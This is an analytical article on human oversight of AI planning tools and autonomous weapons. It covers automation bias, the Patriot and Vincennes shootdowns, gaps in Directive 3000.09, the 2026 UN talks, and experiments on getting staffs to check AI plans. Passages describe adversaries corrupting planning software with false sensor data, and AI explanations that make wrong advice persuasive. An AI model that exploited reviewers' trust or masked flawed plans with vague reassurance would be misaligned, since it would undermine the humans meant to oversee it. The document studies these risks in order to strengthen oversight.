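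It is uncertain whether armies will use faster software to do more checking or just to carry out more strikes. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis of US strikes in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early AI targeting reduced harm to civilians, and harm increased after its introduction. This does not show that AI caused the increase, because the number of strikes and the rules for approving them can change at the same time.

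## How does an unchecked plan make autonomous weapons less safe?

With the targeting systems described so far, a person approves each strike, even if they spend only seconds on it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The last human decision may then be to approve the plan that sends the weapon out. In that case, if the staff approves the plan without reading it, nobody will check it before the weapon fires.

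Few drones work this way yet. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that no army has fielded a drone that does everything itself, from planning its route to choosing how to strike, though Russia's V2U comes closest. CSIS expects this to change, because most drones become useless when jamming cuts the link to their operator. Some air defence systems, however, have had automatic firing modes for decades.

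### What the weapon takes from the plan

Suppose the brigade that plans to cross a river at 6 a.m. has drones that can find and attack artillery without an operator. Before launch, somebody has to enter the mission parameters: a search area, a time window, a target type and a maximum number of attacks. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), lists the same four kinds of limit. Under that draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous when a person has set its target parameters.

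| What the plan supplies | In the example | A possible planning error |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A box beyond the far bank | The box includes a village that nobody evacuated |
| Time window | 4:00 to 5:40 a.m. | The crossing moves forward, and friendly scouts are in the box by 5:00 |
| Target type | Self-propelled howitzers | The description is loose enough to fit a combine harvester |
| Limit on force | Six attacks | Somebody enters 60 |
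| Who else is present | No civilians or friendly troops | Families have come back for their animals |

The assumption in the last row may not correspond to any setting in the weapon. The staff accepts the assumption, then chooses a large area or a loose target description because of it. An officer who checked the drones' settings against the plan would find that they matched, even if the area was full of people.

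A plan that the commander approves at midnight may also be out of date when a drone attacks at 5:30. How much this matters depends on the target. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. The bus is a lawful target only while the enemy uses it to carry soldiers, whereas tanks and military radars are military by nature. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. Such a rule would make an outdated plan less dangerous, because a tank is still military equipment hours later.

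### Why the test results depend on the plan

A weapon's validated conditions are the places, targets and circumstances in which testers have found that it behaves as intended. Suppose the testers flew the brigade's drones over open country in dry weather, against three types of howitzer, with no large farm vehicles nearby. They could predict little from those tests about what the drones will do over a wet village at harvest time.

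The safety case for a weapon, the documented argument that it is safe enough to use, therefore relies partly on people to keep the weapon within its validated conditions. They should do this during planning. If the staff accepts the software's plan without reading it, nobody has done so, although the signature on the plan suggests that somebody has.

In an example with invented numbers, a weapon engages one target per mission, and it engages the wrong one 1% of the time inside its validated conditions and 15% of the time outside them. An unchecked plan that sends the weapon outside those conditions would make a wrong engagement 15 times as likely.

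| Per 1,000 missions | Good planning | Poor planning |
|---|---|---|
| Missions outside validated conditions | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong engagements inside | 9.8 | 8 |
| Wrong engagements outside | 3 | 30 |
| All wrong engagements | 12.8 (1.28%) | 38 (3.8%) |

Poor planning triples the error rate with the same weapon. Improving the weapon in the conditions its testers already cover would not make up for this, because even if it made no mistakes in those conditions, poor planning would still produce 30 wrong engagements, more than twice the total under good planning. Investigators who retested the weapon after an accident would measure a 1% error rate again, and might wrongly conclude that the accident was bad luck.

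The example probably oversimplifies the problem. An army rarely knows the error rate outside the validated conditions, since nobody has tested the weapon there. The number of engagements may also differ between conditions. A drone that mistakes farm machinery for artillery will find more false targets in farming country. If missions outside the validated conditions led to twice as many engagements as the others, the overall error rate under poor planning would be about 5.7%.

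Checking the plan can prevent many of these errors. If the staff found 70% of the 200 unsuitable missions and moved them back inside the validated conditions, the error rate would fall from 3.8% to 1.84%. If they caught only 20%, like the trusting reviewers in the earlier example, the rate would still be 3.24%.

AI planning could raise or lower the share of unsuitable missions. Software that scores plans by the number of enemy guns destroyed will send the drones wherever the guns are, unless its inputs include the conditions in which the drones were tested. Those conditions may be listed only in a manual that the software has never processed. But an optimiser that treated them as a fixed limit, as CONCORD does with fuel and closed airspace, would check every mission against them and might well do better than a tired staff. A commander can find out before the operation starts which kind of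 tool the staff has.

Broader testing also helps, because it leaves fewer conditions in which the weapon's behaviour is unknown. The ICRC wants to keep a requirement in the UN experts' summer 2026 draft for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". But testers can't cover every combination of weather, terrain and bystanders, so somebody will still have to compare each mission with the conditions tested.

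### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, chose to fire.

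The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found several causes, mostly in how the coalition had prepared and deployed the battery. The software used generic criteria to recognise anti-radiation missiles, and the inquiry thought these should have been much tighter, based on the known threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, which limited its contact with other units. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. In terms of the river example, the target type was defined too loosely and the assumption about who else was present was wrong.

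Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but didn't order them to fire. Because the system was in its automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. But in the Iraq war, Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

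Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile and the battery always fires. In a war with 500 enemy missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, the expected number of friendly aircraft shot down is 0.1. With nine missiles and 41,000 flights, it is about four. The software is equally accurate in both wars, but in the second, almost a third of its engagements are against friendly aircraft. The rate of one in 10,000 is invented, but the task force made a similar point. It reasoned that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units had potentially millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even very rare failures could kill people.

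The Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software, according to the task force, so automation bias probably played a part. But the battery that shot down the Tornado had poor communications and a minute to decide, so its crew had little chance of finding the fault. Only the people who prepared the system for Iraq, weeks or months earlier, had time to question the classification criteria.

### The USS Vincennes in 1988

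The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's recorded data showed an airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and one had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at the same airport. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its captain had received intelligence about a possible attack that weekend. Navy investigators concluded that stress and a fixed expectation of attack may have distorted how the crew read the data.

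Letting the machine decide would not necessarily have prevented the attack. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. But the airport served both civilian and military flights, and the crew initially labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy". An automatic weapon that acted on this label rather than the system's data could have fired too. One with a rule never to attack a climbing aircraft with a civilian code would probably not have fired.

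In both cases, someone had made a wrong assumption about who was in the sky. The Patriot crew followed software built around that assumption, and the Vincennes crew kept theirs despite correct data. Removing people from the decision would have helped only if the weapon's rules had let the data override the assumption.

### Directive 3000.09 and the software that writes the plan

The US Department of Defense sets out its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions and aims to make failures less likely and less harmful. It requires weapons to be tested under realistic conditions and designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

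In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive leaves a gap by not covering software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They think such software has escaped scrutiny because a person still makes the formal decision, even though the software has already shaped the options.

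The gap is a particular problem when the software plans missions for autonomous weapons. The directive covers the brigade's drones but not the tool that chose their search area. Under the 2023 text, the Department of Defense requires a new senior review if a modified weapon's missions, environments or targets differ substantially from those of the version it approved. A plan can create the same difference by sending an unmodified drone to a village instead of open country.

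Some rules apply to such a plan. The directive requires anyone who authorises the use of these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the safety rules. Congress has also ordered the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways acknowledge. But the duty of care falls on the officer who approves the plan, so it offers little protection if he approves it without reading it.

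The memo also describes how an enemy could exploit the software, for example by feeding it false sensor data. This is especially worrying with autonomous weapons. An enemy who can't make a tractor look like a howitzer to the drone might still make the planning tool locate the howitzers in a village, where the drone would then search among tractors.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision-support systems. Their proposals include a named person accountable for each engagement, readable records of the software's reasoning, and legal reviews of the software as a "means or method of warfare". They would also require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. This review suits a target list, but nobody can review the targets a drone picks after launch. For autonomous weapons, the equivalent would be for a named officer to confirm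 that the mission parameters fall within the validated conditions.

CSIS would go further and redefine an autonomous weapon as any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. A strict reading would still exclude a tool like COA-GPT, because a person approves its plans. But CSIS also wants the directive to cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could include almost any planning software and perhaps much of logistics. The IAPS proposal is easier to apply because it specifies the kind of software it covers.

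Either change would have to go into the next version of the directive. As of March 2026, the directive had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and called for tighter definitions. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest the Pentagon has published.

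Congress's annual defence bill would write some of the directive's testing protocols into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. These reports would be much more useful if they recorded whether each mission was within the weapon's validated conditions, because Congress could then tell whether the weapon or the plan was at fault.

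The Pentagon has been removing limits that suppliers place on the use of their AI models. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Lawful uses can include ones that nobody has tested. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company.

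### Which planning errors can safeguards catch?

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that human judgement doesn't have to come at the moment of firing. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to the UN talks, which argued that an operator who reflexively approves every recommended strike exercises little judgement, and that automation can put judgement into practice. The argument is fair, and it also applies to an officer who reflexively approves a plan. If the staff doesn't exercise judgement either, the only human judgement left is what the designers and commanders built in beforehand.

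| Safeguard | Planning errors it can catch | Planning errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Geofence (a boundary the weapon may not cross) | A route or pursuit that would take it outside the approved area | The wrong area in the plan |
| Abort rule | A danger that somebody listed and the weapon can sense | A danger that nobody listed or the weapon can't sense |
| Target recognition on board | No howitzer where the plan expected one | A lookalike, or a building whose use has changed |
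| Advance control directive | A situation that commanders foresaw and rehearsed | A situation they didn't foresee |

A geofence reliably keeps a weapon inside the planned area, but it does not help if that area is wrong. A second boundary would help more if different people drew it from different data, for example around every known school and hospital. Any overlap with the planned area would then reveal the mistake before launch.

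US policy, under Directive 3000.09, already requires a weapon to stop or request further input if it can't complete an engagement as its operators intended. Armies want autonomy partly because the enemy jams their radio links, so the weapon often won't be able to reach its operators and will have to stop. The rule also depends on the weapon detecting that something is wrong. A drone can detect that its time has run out, and perhaps that people are standing near its target, but not that the evacuation report in the plan was false.

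Suppose, in the same invented example, that an abort rule stops 60% of missions outside the validated conditions and mistakenly stops 10% of sound missions. Under poor planning, the rule reduces wrong engagements from 38 to about 19 per 1,000 planned missions, but it also stops 80 sound missions. Good planning without an abort rule results in 12.8 wrong engagements per 1,000 and stops no sound missions. An enemy who learned the rule could also trigger it deliberately by parking guns beside civilians.

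Target recognition would catch the simplest planning errors. If the plan sends a drone to attack a howitzer in what is actually an empty field, the drone finds nothing to attack. But recognition is also the function most likely to fail outside the validated conditions, so a plan that sends the drone into such conditions makes this check less reliable. The 15% error rate in the worked example already includes recognition, so it shouldn't be counted again as extra protection. Recognition would also do little to protect a target like the school at Minab, because a camera may not show what people use a building for.

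The fourth safeguard is the advance control directive, which Devitt (2023) proposes in *Meaningful Human Command*. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which a patient records what doctors should do once he can no longer decide. A commander would decide before the mission, with expert advice and without time pressure, what an autonomous system may do in various circumstances. The people responsible would work with the system in simulations and exercises before signing. They would slow down a fast system, such as a cyber defence, so that they could follow each decision, and speed up a slow one, such as a long-range undersea drone. After an incident, investigators could compare what happened with what the commander had authorised.

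An advance control directive could catch several of the errors in the river example. It might forbid launch unless somebody has confirmed the evacuation within the past two hours, or limit the drones to terrain where testers have flown them. Commanders could write these rules months before the battle, so the rules would still apply when the staff had ten minutes to plan. Rehearsal might also reveal missing rules, for instance if the simulated drones kept attacking harvesters.

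The medical comparison has limits. Unlike a patient, a commander accepts risks mostly for other people. A doctor can also recognise that the patient never imagined the present situation, which a weapon may be unable to do. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough for this approach, and offers a way to think about such contracts rather than a finished set of legal requirements. If a language model drafted the directive and a busy commander signed it unread, the commander would still be accepting an unchecked plan, just a few months earlier.

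None of the four safeguards would reveal that a plan has the wrong aim. If the greatest danger to the crossing is a minefield, the drones can stay in their area, recognise every howitzer correctly and obey every abort rule while the bridge crews drive into the mines. The weapon shouldn't correct such a plan by itself. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states should ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. This rule prevents a drone from widening its own search, but it also means only a person can correct a bad plan.

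### The UN decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting at the UN in Geneva agreed to spend two years discussing possible rules, binding or optional, for lethal autonomous weapons. The United States had proposed five years of talks on nonbinding guidelines, while the Red Cross had wanted binding rules within one year, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The decision itself does not restrict any weapons. The existing laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, however, so NPR goes too far in calling them "unregulated".

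The talks can build on a report that the expert group adopted by consensus on 4 September. It recommends that governments endorse its list of possible elements for an agreement. As the chair described them in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, these include a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia sees no need for new restrictions and wants each state to choose its own methods of control. Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations, according to a separate United Nations transcript.

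The December 2025 draft came closest to addressing the problem of unchecked plans. It called for states to limit each weapon's targets, duration, area and number of engagements, to test it in realistic simulations, and to reduce automation bias "as much as possible". This wording was provisional, and later versions changed some of it. By August 2026, the text no longer restricted the weapons to targets that are military by nature, and the ICRC was asking for that limit to be restored.

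Like Directive 3000.09, the draft applies to weapons and not to planning tools. It covers a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Software that only writes the plan is not covered, even if it chooses all four of the weapon's limits. But under the draft, states should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. A commander who has not read the plan could hardly do so, whether a person or software wrote it.

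## What gets planning teams to check?

Most proposed remedies for unchecked plans have never been tested on a planning staff. In the best trials, members of the public chose ingredients or reviewed AI-written drafts, and they still accepted a lot of bad advice even with the remedies that helped. Every remedy also takes time or people, which are scarce on a busy staff.

### Leave the arithmetic to software

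The easiest remedy is an automatic check of hard limits such as fuel, range and stocks. Suppose an AI's plan sends 60 lorries to a town 150 km away and back, and each burns half a litre per kilometre. The round trip takes 9,000 litres. If the depot holds only 7,000, a simple program can reject the plan before an officer reads it. The check takes a second, so it is worth running under almost any deadline.

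Such a check would probably have shown that Donovan's plan at the War College exceeded the available resources. The missile-planning software that Boussemart and colleagues tested had its limits built in, so a participant in a hurry could safely accept its plan.

Somebody has to enter the limits and keep the stock figures current, though. If the depot issued 3,000 litres overnight and nobody recorded it, the program may pass a plan that will strand the column. A pass may also encourage the staff to skip checking things the program has no data on, such as whether the road is flooded or whether the attack serves the commander's aim. It would be safer for the program to list what it checked than to show a green tick.

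### Draft first, then look

Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think a problem through before "running it by" an AI, and then to use its output to look for their own blind spots. A staff that has made its own sketch can compare the AI's plan with it. In the river-crossing example, officers who had already written "mines on the far bank" would notice that the AI had sent every drone to look for artillery.

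There is fairly good evidence that AI output influences people more when they see it first, but none of it comes from planning staffs. Swaroop and colleagues' participants agreed with the AI's bad advice less often when they gave their own answer first, especially under time pressure. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that an AI summary of a product's reviews influenced shoppers' opinions more when they read it before the customers' reviews. The customers' reviews had the same influence whether they came first or second, so the AI summary seems to have acted as an anchor.

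Drafting first takes time, and the staff's draft may be worse than the AI's, as the DASH-3 results suggest. A staff that has spent half an hour on a poor plan may defend it against a better one. The staff could limit both problems by taking five minutes to write down the commander's aim, the main effort and the greatest danger before opening the AI's plan.

### Prompts that interrupt acceptance

Designers can also make the software pause so that people have to think before they go on. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function.

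In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw them.

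| | No AI | AI's advice shown at once | AI's advice with a forcing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The prompts reduced how often people followed wrong advice by 16 percentage points, a modest effect (a standardised difference of 0.36). On a stricter measure, which also counted the replacement, the drop from 30% to 26% was not statistically significant. People without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong.

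The averages in the table also imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient less often with a prompt (about 67% of the time) than without one (about 72%). Forcing therefore gained about 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right, so it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about one time in five. The loss is a rough estimate from rounded figures and could be zero. A commander might want the prompt even with a much more accurate tool, because stranding a battalion is far worse than rewriting a sound plan.

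The three prompts did not differ significantly. Waiting 30 seconds may work about as well as answering first, which would help a staff short of time, but the groups were too small to rank the prompts.

Forcing prompts don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with an AI's recommendations. Three forcing prompts failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. If officers are similar, the prompts may be least effective for those who most need them.

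### Show the assumptions and a real alternative

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to military planning. In it, 214 people in Britain and the United States reviewed AI-written plans for five office writing tasks, along with a draft the AI had produced from each plan. Three of the five plans each contained one planted error, such as a missing step.

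One group took a short quiz on the assumptions behind steps in the plan. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth got no prompt. The quiz-only group accepted flawed plans least often and the what-if-only group most often. The difference between these two groups was small but statistically significant (Cramér's V of 0.19, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Neither differed significantly from the group with no prompt.

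A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. It ranks the four groups for accuracy in the opposite order, with the assumptions group last. But it also shows people doing better on the flawed plans, whereas the raw figures show them doing worse. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had counted wrong answers as right. In that case, its results would favour the assumptions quiz even over no prompt. This is an inference from the published results, and only the original data could confirm it.

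Participants rated the combination of the two prompts as the most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce how often they accepted flawed plans. An army should therefore test whether its prompts work instead of asking officers which ones they like.

For a river crossing, the software might list three assumptions: the bridge can carry tanks, the enemy battery has not moved since midnight, and the depot will be open by four. An officer can check each with a call. But if the model failed to account for something in the plan, it may also leave it out of the list. A language model also wrote the quiz in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment. The staff should therefore add at least one assumption of its own.

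Showing planners rival plans is meant to make them compare the options. It would also help with Talbert's triage trap, in which the software hides the better option. The plans have to differ on an important decision, such as whether to cross in the north, cross in the south or go around. Three versions of the northern crossing would take three times as long to read and give planners little choice. No trial has shown that rival plans make military staffs check more, and Layton and colleagues warned that people might fixate on the computer's options.

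### When explanations help

An explanation can restore deserved trust in a tool, but it can also make the tool's wrong advice more persuasive. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, even incorrect ones. It also cites five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

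Suppose the AI writes, "60 lorries driving 300 km each at half a litre per kilometre need 9,000 litres, and the depot holds 12,000." An officer can compare the last figure with the depot's stock report in a minute and see whether the plan is short of fuel. If the AI instead writes, "Logistics are adequate and consistent with doctrine," the officer learns nothing about the fuel, because a language model can produce that sentence as easily for a bad plan as for a good one.

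A useful explanation would look different if the plan were wrong. *AI Watchdog* mentions a study in which people who saw part of an AI's solution relied less on its wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, and people who saw the whole solution relied on them least. In another study, people found it easier to verify and steer an AI's data analysis when the software split the task into goals and assumptions they could edit.

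The cost is reading time, which software could reduce by explaining only the few points on which the plan depends.

### Give somebody the job of attacking the plan

A separate cell that looks for faults has no work of its own to protect. At the War College, an officer who had not helped build on Donovan's plan would have found it easier to say that the plan had to change.

Experimental support for having a cell attack the plan is weak. Skitka's crews of two did no better than people working alone, though the second person had other work to do and hadn't been told to attack anything. The cell's independence probably matters more than its size. It should read the mission and the intelligence, then write down how the operation could fail, before reading the AI's plan. If it starts with the AI's plan and the AI's summary of the intelligence, it may miss whatever the AI missed.

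Taking four officers from a staff of sixteen removes a quarter of its planners. A smaller headquarters could instead have AI generate awkward questions about a plan that people wrote, as the brigade at Fort Polk did. If AI wrote the plan, the same model is a poor choice for critiquing it.

### Accountability for accuracy

Experiments that tried to make people feel responsible mostly had little effect, but one older study is an exception. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that it matters what people answer for, because an officer who has to justify his speed rather than his accuracy has a reason to skip the check.

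In his Modern War Institute article, Hay worried that officers could use the AI's recommendation to shield themselves from blame. To prevent this, a commander could announce that "the AI recommended it" will count neither for nor against anyone, and that officers must show what they checked. Wilcox and Metcalf similarly want staff officers to "own" a problem as if the outcome affected them personally.

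If commanders punish only the acceptance of bad plans, officers can protect themselves by refusing good ones. To prevent this, officers would have to answer for both accepting bad plans and refusing good ones. A good result doesn't prove that an officer checked the plan carefully, since a flawed plan may succeed because the enemy made a worse mistake. Reviewing what the officer knew and checked at the time is fairer than judging by the result, but it takes longer.

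### Let trainees see it fail

Wilcox and Metcalf recommend making models fail in training before using them in operations, so that planners see the models' limits for themselves. Hay compares this to practising with a map and compass in case GPS fails. He wants units to train in conditions where the AI is missing, manipulated or wrong.

In the hiring experiment *Check the box!*, participants who heard about the system's errors checked more, though they did not necessarily make better decisions. Seeing a machine fail may also keep people alert, since they catch more of its errors when its reliability varies.

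Lessons about a model's failures go out of date when the model changes. Officers who watched GPT-4o guess at travel times may waste effort rechecking the arithmetic of a newer tool that uses a route planner, and miss what it leaves out. Instructors need examples for each new version, and should include cases where the tool was right and the trainees were wrong. Otherwise trainees may learn to ignore the tool, as Dobos and colleagues' trainees may have ignored the video labels after being warned that the labels might be wrong.

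### Why less bias can come with more aversion

Making officers more suspicious of everything will reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion, so reducing both requires helping them tell good plans from bad ones.

In a hypothetical example, a tool writes 100 plans, ten of which are wrong. Before training, a staff accepts four of the ten wrong plans and rejects nine of the 90 right ones. After training, it accepts two of the wrong plans and rejects 27 of the right ones. The training has halved the staff's bias, but the staff now rejects 18 more right plans. This is an improvement only if accepting a wrong plan does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

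Kahn and colleagues rightly argue that people who aren't biased towards AI need not be averse to it, because they may just use it as intended. Training should aim for that kind of use. But a staff that can't tell good plans from bad ones may show both high automation bias and high aversion, although Kahn and colleagues argue that high bias necessarily means low aversion.

### Decisions that nobody may rush

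A commander can specify before an operation which decisions always require a particular check, however fast events move. These might include striking a building from an old target file, committing the reserve, or launching autonomous weapons near a town. Setting these checks in advance protects the staff from deadlines set by their own side. At Minab, US forces would have lost little by requiring someone to compare every fixed target with a recent image.

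No trial has tested such lists on planning staffs. The enemy may learn what slows the staff down, or each branch may add its own decisions until the list covers everything. A rule should require a specific check rather than a waiting time, since a busy officer can spend ten compulsory minutes on something else. Someone must have the authority to waive the check when delay would kill people, and should record the reason.

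Wilcox and Metcalf doubt that step-by-step rules and checklists are much use while the technology changes so quickly. Their objection is stronger against rules about a particular tool than against rules about a decision, because some checks, such as finding out whether a village is empty, are needed whichever model writes the plan.

### A wargame that would measure the problem

Organisers could measure how much planners defer to the AI by preparing its plans in advance. Ghosh and colleagues' experiment is a useful template because everyone reviewed the same plans, and the researchers counted how often people accepted errors separately from how often they rejected sound plans.

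The organisers would write a set of plans with an AI, confirm that they were sound, and plant one error in some of them. They would run each of those plans through a simulation with and without the error to measure its severity. A missing fuel convoy might lead to the loss of 5% of the force, and an unnoticed minefield to the loss of 30%. A few experienced planners with no deadline would then confirm that a careful reader can find the errors.

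| What the organisers vary | Settings | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error | None, minor or severe | Whether teams catch the errors that matter most |
| Order | AI's plan first, or the team's own draft first | Whether drafting first helps |
| Deadline | 20 or 60 minutes | Whether haste leads to more wrong plans accepted, more right plans refused, or both |
| Stated author | AI or a staff officer | Whether people defer to AI in particular or to any finished draft |

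The organisers would assign teams to these settings at random. Teams that draft first must get the same total time as the others, or the effect of the order could not be separated from the effect of the deadline. For every plan, observers would record whether the team accepted, repaired or refused it, how long the team took to find the error, and which documents it opened. The document records would help distinguish teams that never looked at the fuel table from teams that looked and missed the shortage. A few teams should plan without AI, to show what the AI adds.

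The main results would be the share of wrong plans that teams accept and the share of right plans that they refuse. Plans that teams revise need a separate count, because a revision may fix the planted error or spoil a good plan.

The number of teams needed depends on how large an effect the organisers hope to detect. Suppose drafting first reduces the acceptance of wrong plans from 64% to 48%, as the forcing prompts did in the food experiment. Detecting that with 80% probability takes about 150 judgements of wrong plans in each group. If every team judges three wrong plans, and judgements within a team are moderately correlated (0.3), each group needs about 80 teams. With four officers per team, the game needs about 640 officers in total. The organisers can use the same teams to test the effect of the deadline, but testing whether drafting first helps more under a short deadline would take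 about four times as many teams for an effect of the same size.

The wrong plans should also be fairly rare. Ghosh and colleagues put errors in three plans out of five, and officers who met that many would soon start looking for them. Mixing three wrong plans with twelve sound ones would be closer to the error rate of a good tool, but the game would take several days, so a staff college could spread it over a term.

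Students in a classroom are not tired or in danger. Hay wants the Army to run experiments at its combat training centres as well as in wargames, varying stress, fatigue and tempo. He also wants it to compare ways of presenting the AI's output, such as confidence scores, ranked lists and colour codes. A training centre would be more realistic than a classroom, but it can put far fewer teams through the same problem.

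### What states have promised

Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. Under the provision they quote, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand what it can and can't do, and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The provision covers planning software as well as weapons, but it concerns training rather than results, so a state could claim to have met it with an annual lecture.

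The text from the UN expert group, the GGE on LAWS, covers only lethal autonomous weapons. Under its December 2025 draft, states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate" automation bias and provide understandable interfaces, guidance and training. The May 2025 version had called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" the bias, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* notes the change. Prevention is a better aim than correction, but the older wording came closer to requiring a test, because a state can't detect bias without measuring it in some way.

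The draft still referred to bias during the last two days of the talks. A transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability and bias. On 4 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to keep the references to preventing and mitigating bias. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the November conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

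Nobody appears to measure whether states comply. Neither the declaration nor the December draft sets an acceptable error rate, prescribes a test or appoints anyone to inspect the results. Under the draft, states must have internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may break the laws of war. Those mechanisms would miss a plan that nobody checked if it killed only the army's own soldiers or happened to succeed. Kahn and colleagues write that states are still working out which methods reduce the bias, so an inspector would have no agreed standard to apply.

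States could promise instead to run a planted-error test every year and report both rates. Armies would be reluctant to publish figures from which an enemy could learn how often their officers accept a bad plan. They might agree to share the rates with allies, or publish the test's method and date but keep the results secret.
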